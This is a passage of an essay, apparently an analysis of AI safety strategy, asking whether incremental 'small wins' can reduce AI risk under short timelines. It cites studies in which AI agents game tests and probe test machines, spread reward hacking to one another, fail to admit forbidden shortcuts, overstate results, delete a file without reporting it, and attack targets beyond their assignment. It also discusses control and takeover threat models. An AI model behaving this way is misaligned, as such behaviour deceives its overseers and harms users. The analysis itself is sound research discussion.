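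The recent forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028.

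Their main reason was a November 2026 report on Anthropic by METR, the evaluation group. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%.

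This is a lot to conclude from one report. The Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation and estimated a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly leave out any further speedup from automation, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

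Forecasts have also moved a lot in a short time, both earlier and later. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, Brendan Halstead gave only a 60% chance that by January 2030 a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Three months later, Halstead joined the others in expecting a more demanding milestone in 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that forecasters mostly moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in the first months of 2026. An employee who plans a six-year series of wins around today's forecast will probably have to revise the plan.

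The forecasting website Metaculus falls between these extremes. Its median date for AGI was February 2033 as of September 4, 2026, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. For deadlines across this whole range, the table shows the model's chance of reaching a total of 100 in time, both when wins grow by 10% each time and when they do not grow.

| Median time left | Matching forecast | 4 wins a year, growing | 10 wins a year, growing | 4 wins a year, no growth |
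|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 3 years | None (illustrative) | 22% | 55% | under 1% |
| 6.5 years | AGI (Metaculus) | 50% | 76% | 7% |
| 10 years | None (illustrative) | 64% | 84% | 18% |
| 24 years | AGI, if it comes before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | 83% | 93% | 49% |

The last row is slightly too pessimistic, because the panel's experts think a very early arrival is less likely than an exponential distribution implies. With 24 years, momentum helps but isn't essential, since wins that never grow still have nearly an even chance. With six or seven years, the strategy depends on momentum. With one year, a series that relies on later wins being larger will probably fail at either pace. Staff who believe the shortest forecasts should therefore judge each win by what it would achieve if nothing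 followed it.

### The plan of 2024

AI safety researchers have already tried one plan that depended on having enough time. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the plan as it stood in mid-2024 and compares it with the situation in April 2026. The plan had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly by getting companies to promise that they would stop if tests found dangerous abilities.
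2. Build AI that could make researchers two or three times as productive, and keep it under control with methods that did not have to work on anything more powerful.
3. Use that AI, in the time bought by the first step, to solve the remaining technical and political problems.

Its supporters thought it was impossible to halt AI development immediately, but hoped governments and companies would agree to pause once the danger was clear. They put the least effort into the third step, which many of them expected to improvise.

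People largely did the work, much of which consisted of modest projects they could finish. They took jobs at Anthropic, built tests for dangerous abilities, and developed ways to align and control the models of the day. They also explored research that was not yet practical, hoping AI could take it over later.

Some of this held up well. Most of the safety teams at AI companies and the government institutes that test models still existed in 2026, and many had grown. The improvised alignment methods that *Have we already lost?* describes kept working in more capable models than some people had expected. That was the view in April, before Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August.

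The first step went badly. Most other companies adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, and many never mention withdrawing a model from use. Anthropic then made its own much less strict. Meanwhile, AI improved so fast that, according to *Have we already lost?*, nobody could rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. The more ambitious research programs had not produced major results, and the US government had become openly hostile to AI safety as a cause. People were still winning small improvements, but they had not gained the time in which those improvements were supposed to add up.

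In the model, the chance of success depends only on the ratio between the time the wins take and the median time left. Doubling the median from 3 years to 6 therefore raises the chance from 22% to 47%, as does doubling the number of wins each year. A delay adds no protection by itself and may look like a failure to finish anything, but it gives every other project a better chance. This is a reason for safety staff to put some of their effort into slowing development, even if they could achieve several smaller wins in the same time.

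The posts are one person's quick recollection, and a commenter objected that the plan belonged to one circle of researchers, not the whole field. The plan's poor result also doesn't mean that a more confrontational plan would have bought more time. The series' answer to the question in its title is no, partly because fast progress has made the risks concrete, for example in the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and people tend to be more reasonable about concrete dangers than abstract ones. Fast progress may therefore make some small wins easier to get, even though it leaves less time for them.

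### Faster safety work and longer timelines

One good reply from people who favor gradual work is that AI can speed up safety research too. If AI tools let a team build a test in a week instead of two months, the estimate of four wins a year may be far too low.

But the same tools also bring the deadline closer. Suppose AI doubles the pace of safety work from four wins a year to eight and halves the median time left from 3 years to 18 months. The chance of finishing in time is still 22%, but it falls to 5% if safety work stays at four wins a year. AI tools therefore help only if they speed up safety work more than they speed up everything else at the company.

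AI may speed up some of the work behind small wins. Supporters of the 2024 plan thought AI would be most useful on tasks that people can specify precisely and check easily, and many safety tests fit that description. It is harder to see how AI would speed up the rest of a small win. Weick's definition requires an implemented outcome, so someone has to persuade a manager to use the test, and perhaps a board to let it block a release. If they take as long as before to decide, staff could end up with many tests that nobody has agreed to act on.

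The second reply is that people should do slow work in case there is plenty of time, because that is when it helps most. If the deadline is a year away, a slow series of wins will probably fail regardless, so people lose nothing by planning for a longer future. This is a sound argument for projects that produce nothing for several years, such as training new researchers, because they can only be useful if the deadline is late.

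The model's result is different when the pace of work can change. Suppose extra staff raise the pace from four wins a year to five. With a median of 1 year, this adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time. With a median of 3 years it adds about 8 points, and with 10 years about 6. With 24 years it adds only 3, because the work would probably have been finished in time without them. In this example, extra staff help most when the median is about four years.

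Few people are certain which of these situations they are in. Someone who thinks a 3-year median and a 10-year median equally likely should put the chance of finishing 26 wins in time at about 43%. That makes the work worth doing, but the deadline is still more likely than not to arrive first. The order of the wins then matters as much as their number. Staff can start with the safeguards they would most regret lacking if time ran out, and leave the easy but less important ones for later. This means giving up some of the opportunism that Weick recommended, and probably some early momentum.

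## Whether partial safeguards lower the risk

If time runs out halfway through a series of small wins, a company has only some of the safeguards it needs. Whether that is much better than having none depends on how the safeguards combine and on how careful other companies are, since any of them could produce a dangerous model.

### Layers and thresholds

Suppose a company's models pose a 10% risk of catastrophe, and its safety staff have five safeguards in mind. These numbers, like the others in this example, are only illustrative. The safeguards might work as independent layers, like several inspectors who check the same shipment one after another. If the starting risk is R and each layer removes a fraction r of whatever risk remains, then k layers leave

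R(1 − r)^k

If each layer of safeguards removes a fifth of the remaining risk, five layers cut a 10% risk to 3.3%. The first layer removes 2 percentage points and the fifth only 0.8, so staff who run out of time after three layers still achieve nearly three-quarters of the planned reduction, leaving a risk of 5.1%.

But AI might instead be a threshold risk, which stays nearly unchanged until a full set of safeguards is in place. Suppose there are five ways to steal a model's weights. Locking three of them won't stop a thief who tries every door. If the full set of n safeguards works as well as n layers would, the risk is

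R with fewer than n safeguards, and R(1 − r)^n with all n

If all five safeguards are needed, having only three or four leaves the risk at the full 10%. Suppose the staff have a 70% chance of obtaining each safeguard, independently of the others. On average they will get three or four, but their chance of getting all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the risk is 8.9%, compared with 4.7% if the same safeguards work as layers.

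Against this thief, four locked doors are not four small wins in Weick's sense. They are an unfinished large one.

Staff who can't tell which kind of risk they face still have a reason to complete a set of related safeguards before starting on something easier elsewhere. If they think layers and a threshold are equally likely, the first safeguard lowers their estimate of the risk by 1 percentage point, and the fifth lowers it by nearly 4.

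Partial safeguards lower the risk more for a model that makes occasional mistakes than for one that looks for ways around its restrictions. Locking three of a house's five doors stops most burglars who pick one door at random and give up if it is locked, but it doesn't stop a burglar who tries every door.

Some current models look for ways around a safeguard. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, with and without instructions not to cheat, for example by looking up the answer online. The instructions, which take very little effort to add, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, four cheated more when told not to, and cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the computers that ran the test. More capable models may find such workarounds more often, in which case safeguards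 that work as layers today could become an incomplete set.

### Safeguards that fail together

The calculation for layers assumes that a danger that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose instead that half of all dangers would evade every safeguard, while each safeguard stops 40% of the rest. Any one safeguard on its own still removes a fifth of the risk, but k of them leave

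R(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^k)

The table shows the risk that remains in each case.

| Safeguards in place | Independent layers | Layers that often fail together | All five needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 6.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 5.4% | 3.3% |

Shared failures hardly matter with only one or two safeguards, but they matter more as staff add more of the same kind. Ten independent safeguards would leave a risk of 1.1%, while ten that often fail together would leave 5.0%, and adding more would not lower it further. If all the safeguards catch exactly the same dangers, five reduce the risk no more than one does.

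Safeguards are likely to share weaknesses if they all rely on AI models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, took forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, the models said the shortcuts were wrong less than half the time. If a company had one such model review another's work, the first might therefore not admit to a shortcut and the second might not flag it.

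Models can also pick up bad behavior from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The agents could cheat by submitting work that passed an automated check without solving the problem. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. That share fell to 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. So rejecting one agent's cheat may not stop other agents that see it from cheating.

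Layered safeguards can still help. Anthropic has described an approach called Bumpers, in which developers test and correct a model until they no longer see warning signs, then keep monitoring it after release in case they missed something. This can work despite a flawed test if the monitoring catches what the test missed. A second safeguard that works differently from the first may therefore lower the risk more than a better version of the first.

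### Ten people with little influence

In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris argued for partial protection at a company that mostly ignores the danger. *Ten people on the inside* describes a company in a great hurry that pays lip service to AI risk, where ten employees take misalignment seriously. They have little political capital, so they must make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their measures must be cheap, and the company will drop any that make other employees' work harder. Within their own team, the ten can make the measures as complicated as they like. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power.

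Shlegeris concluded that ten such people are much better than none. This fits a model of independent layers, in which the first safeguard lowers the risk the most. Shlegeris also usually advises people who are thinking of resigning to stay if their company has very few safety staff, which fits the same model. That advice doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many others would try to install sensible measures anyway.

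In the comments, several readers doubted that the ten could do much. One, drawing on experience at Google, objected that almost anything useful disturbs other people's work, and that even getting the information needed for a safeguard means bothering someone on another team. Another agreed and added that engineers leave a working system alone, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

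The main reply was that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would deal mainly with AI the company used internally. The first critic accepted that the ten could probably review some of this use after the fact without much disruption. This exception is much narrower than the free rein Shlegeris had imagined.

Readers also disagreed about how much computing power the ten people would get. If the company divided it equally among perhaps a thousand researchers, they would get 1%. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to say 3% argued that some of their requests, such as using AI to monitor how staff use the company's models, would be obviously reasonable for other reasons too. The critic thought 0.3% more likely, because safety work needs less computing power than making models more capable and is worth less to the company. Another reader pointed out that 3% was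 probably more than OpenAI had promised to its own team for controlling very advanced AI, a promise it did not keep. But the critic thought 0.3% was enough for useful work, so the case doesn't depend on the larger figure.

How much the safeguards lower the risk depends more on who the ten people are. The critic expected ten randomly chosen safety researchers to accomplish little, and the reply conceded that some of them would need unusual drive and political skill. Such people might also have to weaken a measure to keep their colleagues happy. If each layer removed only a twentieth of the remaining risk instead of a fifth, five layers would still lower the risk from 10% to 7.7%, but that would not make the company safe.

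Shlegeris has since become less enthusiastic. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (June 2026), Shlegeris still calls it reasonably likely that a few people installing measures that require little sacrifice will be an important source of protection, but now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices for safety. One worry is that years of thinking about what is practical for a company produced a bias toward making the best of weak influence instead of looking for ways to bring about major changes.

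The post also explains why the number of safeguards can be a poor guide to the risk. Safety staff who negotiate directly with their company, for example by threatening to quit, can ask for whatever reduces the risk most for a given burden on the company. But a company under pressure from the public, regulators or poorly informed employees will choose the least burdensome way to satisfy them. It may end up with five safeguards that look good and remove very little risk. A reader of the post added that models are getting better at hacking and many monitoring systems are themselves open to attack, so one skill could defeat several safeguards at once.

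Shlegeris's ideas came partly from conversations with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) roughly estimates the risk of AI takeover in five situations, from 7% in the most favorable to 75% in the worst, in which almost nobody at the company works on the problem. In the second worst, the company has a small inside team with limited computing power. Greenblatt recommended putting most effort into that situation and the one ranked just above it. These estimates are one person's judgments, but they imply that each increase in effort lowers the risk, which would not be true if effort helped only past a strict threshold.

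### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had defended partial protection earlier, in *Success without dignity*. He thought humanity would have a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. Companies would use flawed safeguards and people would find ways around the rules, but the safeguards could still help, just as a mosquito net with large holes can still prevent malaria. Karnofsky added that most successful human projects, including the eradication of smallpox, look like a mess from close up.

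The argument assumes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Small improvements make a large difference in the middle of the curve and almost none near the bottom. For example, an improvement that would raise a 50% chance to 62% would raise a 0.7% chance only to 1.1%. Karnofsky believed that we are somewhere in the middle, so "every little bit" of research, security and monitoring helps. Someone who believes we are near the bottom can accept the same curve and conclude that small wins are nearly worthless until something much bigger changes.

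Karnofsky considered three reasons why we might be near the bottom:

- AI could become far more capable than its supervisors before anyone has safe AI of roughly human ability to help.
- It may be very hard to build even human-level AI that has no dangerous ambitions of its own.
- A few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumber them.

Karnofsky thought each of these was less than 50% likely to be right, but any one of them could be enough to defeat the argument. If each had a 30% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 66%.

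One of the facts behind this optimism has also changed. When Karnofsky wrote, developers trained the best models mostly on human text, with only a little reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Karnofsky guessed that this situation would get worse, and it has, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which gives models more chances to learn that cheating earns rewards.

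Karnofsky did not think ordinary trial and error would be enough. An 80,000 Hours interview covers his reasons for thinking that people can't simply solve AI's problems gradually as they appear, as they usually do with new technologies. *Success without dignity* is therefore better evidence for having many imperfect safeguards than for introducing them slowly.

### Why small gains may be too small

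Other people concerned about AI think small gains are probably not enough, given the level and speed of the risk. Companies and governments often feel obliged to talk about safety but not to take costly action, a habit that critics call safety washing. Insiders who take whatever they can win will tend to get the measures that cost their company least. Even a short period without adequate protection could be disastrous if AI makes attacks easier than defense, or if there is only one chance to align a system that could take over. In both cases the risk would have a threshold, and which safeguards people had would matter a great deal.

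One response is to build a coalition large enough to win stronger safeguards. But a coalition's proposals tend to get weaker as it grows, because it has to satisfy more members. Legislators weakened California's AI safety bill SB 1047 considerably in 2024, and the governor still vetoed it.

How much this dilution matters again depends on the kind of risk. Suppose a bill with all five safeguards has a 20% chance of passing, and a compromise with four has a 60% chance. If each safeguard lowers the risk independently, the compromise cuts the expected risk from 10% to 6.5%, compared with 8.7% for the full bill. If all five are needed, the expected risk under the full bill is still 8.7%, but the compromise leaves it at 10% even if it passes.

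This is a good argument against accepting a compromise just because it can pass, but a weaker one against small wins in general, because nobody has shown that AI risk has a sharp threshold. People who make the argument usually still want somebody to work on incremental gains, but they want fewer people to do it.

Small wins can also give a false impression of safety. In a discussion in *Buck's Shortform*, a series of short posts by Shlegeris, a reader agreed that people should minimize the total risk even when all their options are awful. But the reader thought they should say openly that the options are awful, because companies have little incentive to admit it. A company that cuts its risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% can truthfully advertise a great improvement, but it should also tell people about the remaining 5%.

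### Risk from other companies

Even a complete set of safeguards at one company does nothing directly about a dangerous model at another. If companies' risks are independent and company i poses a risk r_i, the chance that at least one of n companies causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) … (1 − r_n)

This total can never be lower than the risk from the least careful company. Suppose one company poses a risk of 8% and two others 1.1% each, for a total of 10%. If one of the careful companies halves its risk, the total falls to 9.5%. If both eliminate their risk, it is still 8%. But if the careless company reduces its risk by only a fifth, the total falls to 8.4%, almost as far as if the other two had eliminated theirs.

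AI models differ widely in at least one kind of bad behavior, cheating on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents do this. Across 25 scenarios, the rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

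Suppose someone gives one task each to those two models and three others: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), Google's Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%). If they cheat independently at these rates, there is an 84% chance that at least one cheats. If Anthropic stopped Claude from cheating altogether, that chance would fall by less than 1 percentage point. If Google instead brought Gemini 3.8 Flash down to the rate of Gemini 4 Neon, the chance would fall to 60%.

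These rates measure cheating on everyday tasks, not catastrophes, and they are not a ranking of how dangerous each company is. The rates for two of Google's own models differ by 55 percentage points. Faisal notes that the estimates are also uncertain, ranging from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions. A good score on one test also does not guarantee a good score on another. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Gray Swan's best performer attacked software outside its assigned targets more often than older OpenAI models did.

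A careless company also poses less risk if its models are too weak to do great harm. If one company is far ahead, most of the danger may come from it, and a small win there could lower the risk a lot. Shlegeris suggested that when the leader is irresponsible, more careful companies should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader can adopt. When several companies are about equally advanced, staff at an irresponsible one should focus on keeping their own company from causing a disaster, since people elsewhere can do research that everyone can use.

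A win at one company can reduce the risk at another if the second company copies it. Reluctant companies are more likely to adopt measures that are cheap and disturb nobody. Publicity may also help. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the company's tracker will start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. Such competition is plausible for cheating, since customers don't want agents that delete their files, but less plausible for risks that fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

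Weak safeguards at one company can also loosen those at another. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to relax its precautions if it explained that others had worse ones. Greenblatt also doubts that ordinary employees could do much to influence such high-stakes decisions by pressuring their leaders. A win at a careful company could even increase the total risk if the safeguards make its models slower or more expensive and customers move to a careless competitor.

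The companies' models may also affect each other directly. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. If agents from different companies share their work and react as those agents did, a safeguard that Anthropic tests on Claude alone may work less well when Claude reads the work of a model that cheats half the time. Staff could check this by testing their model in teams with another company's model, and they would not need that company's permission if they could buy access.

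## Learning by small steps when capability may jump

Much of the appeal of small wins is that people can learn from them. People who don't know which safeguard will work can try one, see what happens, and adjust before they try the next. Safety staff can, for example, test their model alongside a competitor's, because the test takes few resources and a bad result does no harm. But the lessons help only if the next model is enough like the last one.

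### Small wins as experiments

Weick compared small wins to miniature experiments, which test people's assumptions about where they will meet resistance. In the campaign against sexist words, for example, campaigners discovered that language was easier to change than anyone had thought, that their opponents were scattered and not very formidable, and that biased words were more common than people had realized. Weick added that people can watch the whole course of events in a small project, so they can tell more easily what caused what. They also see the results soon enough to correct a mistaken theory.

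Charles Lindblom had described a similar method for governments in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). In the textbook account of policymaking, officials settle their goals, list every option, and choose the one that serves the goals best. Lindblom thought this was impossible for complicated problems, because nobody knows enough and people disagree about the goals. In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, pick one, and come back to the problem later. Lindblom called this the method of successive limited comparisons. An official who uses it only has to decide, for example, whether to accept slightly more inflation in return for slightly less unemployment, not how bad one is compared with the other in general.

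Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020) quotes Lindblom's explanation of how making policy in small steps avoids serious lasting mistakes. Earlier steps show officials what similar steps will probably do, and officials never have to predict the effects of a big jump. Each new step lets them check the prediction behind the previous one, and they can often correct an error quickly because the next decision comes soon.

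Weick and Lindblom both rely on feedback from trials. The feedback has to arrive before the next decision that depends on it, the trial has to resemble the case people care about, and someone must still be able to use the lesson if the trial goes badly.

Training an AI model meets all three requirements. A program measures the error in the model's output, changes the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a huge number of times. Each error does almost no harm. Bendor (2015) notes in *Incrementalism* that Lindblom's strategy as a whole has almost disappeared, while parts of it, such as searching close to the current solution and adapting repeatedly, are thriving in fields like computer science. The people who have to make the finished model safe rarely get such good feedback.

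### When past experience stops helping

In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), the political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom that small steps are enough only when the results of present policies are mostly satisfactory, the problems stay much the same, and the means of dealing with them do too. A new technology can end all three conditions. Dror also worried that Lindblom had given officials a respectable excuse for doing very little.

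The Swedish company Facit prospered under such conditions until they ended. *Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck, 1983) recounts how its managers regarded mechanical calculators as their main product and technological change as slow and controllable. They kept making the calculators better and cheaper, and between 1962 and 1970 sales and profits more than doubled and the company grew to 14,000 employees. The managers refused to produce electronic calculators that one of Facit's subsidiaries had designed. They expected customers to switch slowly because Facit's customers liked mechanical calculators, and they had no way of hearing from people who were buying electronic ones. Demand then collapsed, and after two years of losses the board sold the company.

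Facit had plenty of feedback, but from the wrong people. Safety staff could make a similar mistake if they kept improving tests designed for chatbots. Those tests measure whether a model gives dangerous advice, but a good score is little evidence that an agent with internet access won't do the damage itself.

AI meets Dror's conditions only in part. Some alignment methods have kept working at higher levels of capability than people expected, which suggests a fair amount of continuity. But the tasks that companies give their models have changed quickly, and many safety staff don't consider present policies satisfactory.

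Facit survived its mistake. The company also made typewriters and office furniture, and its new managers found that demand for typewriters was at least three times what its factories could produce. They turned the company around in less than a year. An AI company that misjudges a model capable of escaping its control may have nothing comparable to fall back on.

### Trials that are too small or too short

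Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, objected that some policies are indivisible. The main case was crewed spaceflight, where a rocket that takes astronauts only halfway to the moon has failed. Dror, in *Some Normative Implications of a Systems View of Policymaking*, similarly argued that attempts to improve government may achieve nothing if they fall short of a critical threshold, because the rest of the system neutralizes them.

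Thresholds make it hard to learn from a failed trial. Suppose one AI company pauses development for a month to find out whether pacing works. Its competitors carry on, it loses customers, and its executives conclude that pacing is a bad idea. But they have only learned that a company can lose customers by pacing alone. An agreement among all the leading companies might have gone differently.

Still, an indivisible goal doesn't rule out small tests along the way. Apollo was an all-or-nothing commitment, but its engineers learned in stages. Before anyone landed on the moon, crews orbited the Earth, then orbited the moon, and then flew a lander to within about 15 kilometers of the surface and came back. Governments could likewise test a method of checking how chips are used at one data center before relying on it in a treaty.

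Another difficulty, which Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner raised in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979), is that people can't learn from a trial without some theory of what it should do, because they don't know which effects to look for or how long to wait. Some effects appear only above a certain dose, and others are delayed. With a theory of how misbehavior develops over long tasks, for example, Anthropic might have reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for longer than 24 hours.

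Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, presents four conditions that make the method less useful, and finds them implicit in the logic of muddling through. They help to explain why people sometimes build centralized, planned organizations to deal with complicated problems. Lindblom's own list of advantages shows where such trouble could arise with AI:

- Past steps teach little if the next model differs in kind from the last.
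- A decision that looks small, such as giving a model access to the company's research computers, may have very large effects.
- A company may start training its next model before it has finished learning about the current one.
- Nobody can quickly correct the release of a model's weights.

The criticism so far has been that small steps are too cautious or too slow for AI. Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, argues that caution can also be a mistake in safer conditions. If policymakers can see how a policy turns out and change it, they should often try an innovative one even if it would do worse on average, because they can keep it if it works and drop it if it doesn't.

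A made-up example shows why. A company's current testing method finds 10 serious flaws a year. A new method has a 30% chance of finding 30 a year and a 70% chance of finding none, so its average is only 9. Over five years the old method finds 50. If staff try the new method for a year and then keep the better one, they can expect to find

0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 40 = 73

But if they can't go back to the old method, they can expect only 0.3 × 150 = 45. So staff should try fairly bold ideas when they can abandon them later, for example when they run a new test alongside the old one. They should be more careful with changes that look modest but that nobody can undo.

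### Lindblom's reply

In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom replied to the critics that small steps need not be slow. A rapid series of them can change more than an occasional big reform, and each one provokes less opposition. Where American policy moved too slowly, he blamed the number of people who could veto it.

Lindblom also separated how people act from how they think. Someone who takes small steps can still speculate about the distant future, and Lindblom wanted analysts to do more of this. A researcher can work out what would be needed to control an AI far more capable than any person, then spend the week improving a test. This partly answers Dror, because people who think further ahead are less likely to repeat Facit's mistake.

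The critics showed that small steps can fail, but the strongest part of the reply is that a comprehensive plan may be no better. If capability jumps unpredictably, such a plan will probably also be wrong, and a large mistake is usually harder to correct than a small one.

Yet Lindblom's reply is little help against errors that people can't survive, and moving faster helps only up to a point. If users take a month to run into a flaw, a company that releases a model every week will have released four more before it learns of the flaw in the first.

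### Slow, fast and discontinuous progress

How much this matters depends on how AI improves. Progress is slow if people have plenty of time to study each model before a much more capable one replaces it. It is fast but continuous if capability rises quickly without skipping any levels. It is discontinuous if capability jumps, so that no model of intermediate ability exists to study.

Suppose capability doubles every d months, and a company takes L months to test a model, understand the results and act on them. By then, the newest models are more capable by a factor of

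2^(L/d)

Capability has no agreed unit, so the figures in the table only illustrate how the three cases differ.

| Kind of progress | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (doubles every 24 months) | 1.2 times | 1.03 times |
| Fast but continuous (doubles every 2 months) | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| Discontinuous (a sudden tenfold jump) | at least 10 times | at least 10 times |

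When progress is fast but continuous, a small win that cuts the time between finding a flaw and fixing it from six months to one helps a lot. It doesn't help when capability jumps, so staff who expect a jump need a margin of safety, which means safeguards strong enough for a model well beyond any they have tested.

Gradual progress in one skill can also abruptly change what a model can do with it. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps, and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the attack 12% of the time. The completion rate rises to 36% if the model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and to 82% if it succeeds 99% of the time. Staff who measure only single steps would see a modest improvement, and would need to measure complete attacks as well to see the danger growing.

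### AI that does AI research

The main reason to expect very fast progress is that AI may take over AI research. Epoch AI, a research group, tested one part of this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Of the two models that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

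Epoch's result comes from one task, and a model that can't invent a good method may still save researchers a lot of time. METR's November estimate was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both can be true if AI does much of the engineering and people still supply most of the important ideas.

In that case, the human part of the work limits the total speed. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old pace, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

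1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as people. If it does half the work, research goes about twice as fast. If it does 90%, research goes about 9 times as fast, and if it does everything, 100 times. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last tenth, so steady progress in automation could suddenly change the speed of research. Epoch's result suggests that inventing new methods still required people in October 2026, at least for the models Epoch tested. It also suggests watching for a model that can do this well, because such a model would remove one of the main remaining limits on research speed.

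The pace of AI progress after full automation depends on whether AI's research ability improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Economists and forecasters often describe this with r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

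With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and the acceleration fades. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last, so if the first takes six months, the tenth takes about three weeks. Progress would still be continuous, but a company that needed a month to learn from each model would have time to spare at first and too little by the tenth doubling.

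In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates depend heavily on judgment, particularly about r and about how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research.

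### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think trial and error will fail however quickly people learn. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) goes roughly as follows. Developers can safely make mistakes only with AI that is too weak to overpower humanity. At some point they will build an AI that is strong enough. This will differ from every earlier test because the AI could succeed. If the developers' methods fail then, nobody will be left to improve them, so the methods must work on what Yudkowsky has called the first critical try.

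Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but conditions in space are different, and they can't repair it after launch. AI may be harder still because, unlike a probe, it might try to pass its tests.

If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time, because a model with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once. But this holds only for situations like those in the tests. If the model would behave differently when it had a real chance of taking over, we can't use these tests to estimate how often it would fail in that situation, however many it passes.

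### Learning before the critical try

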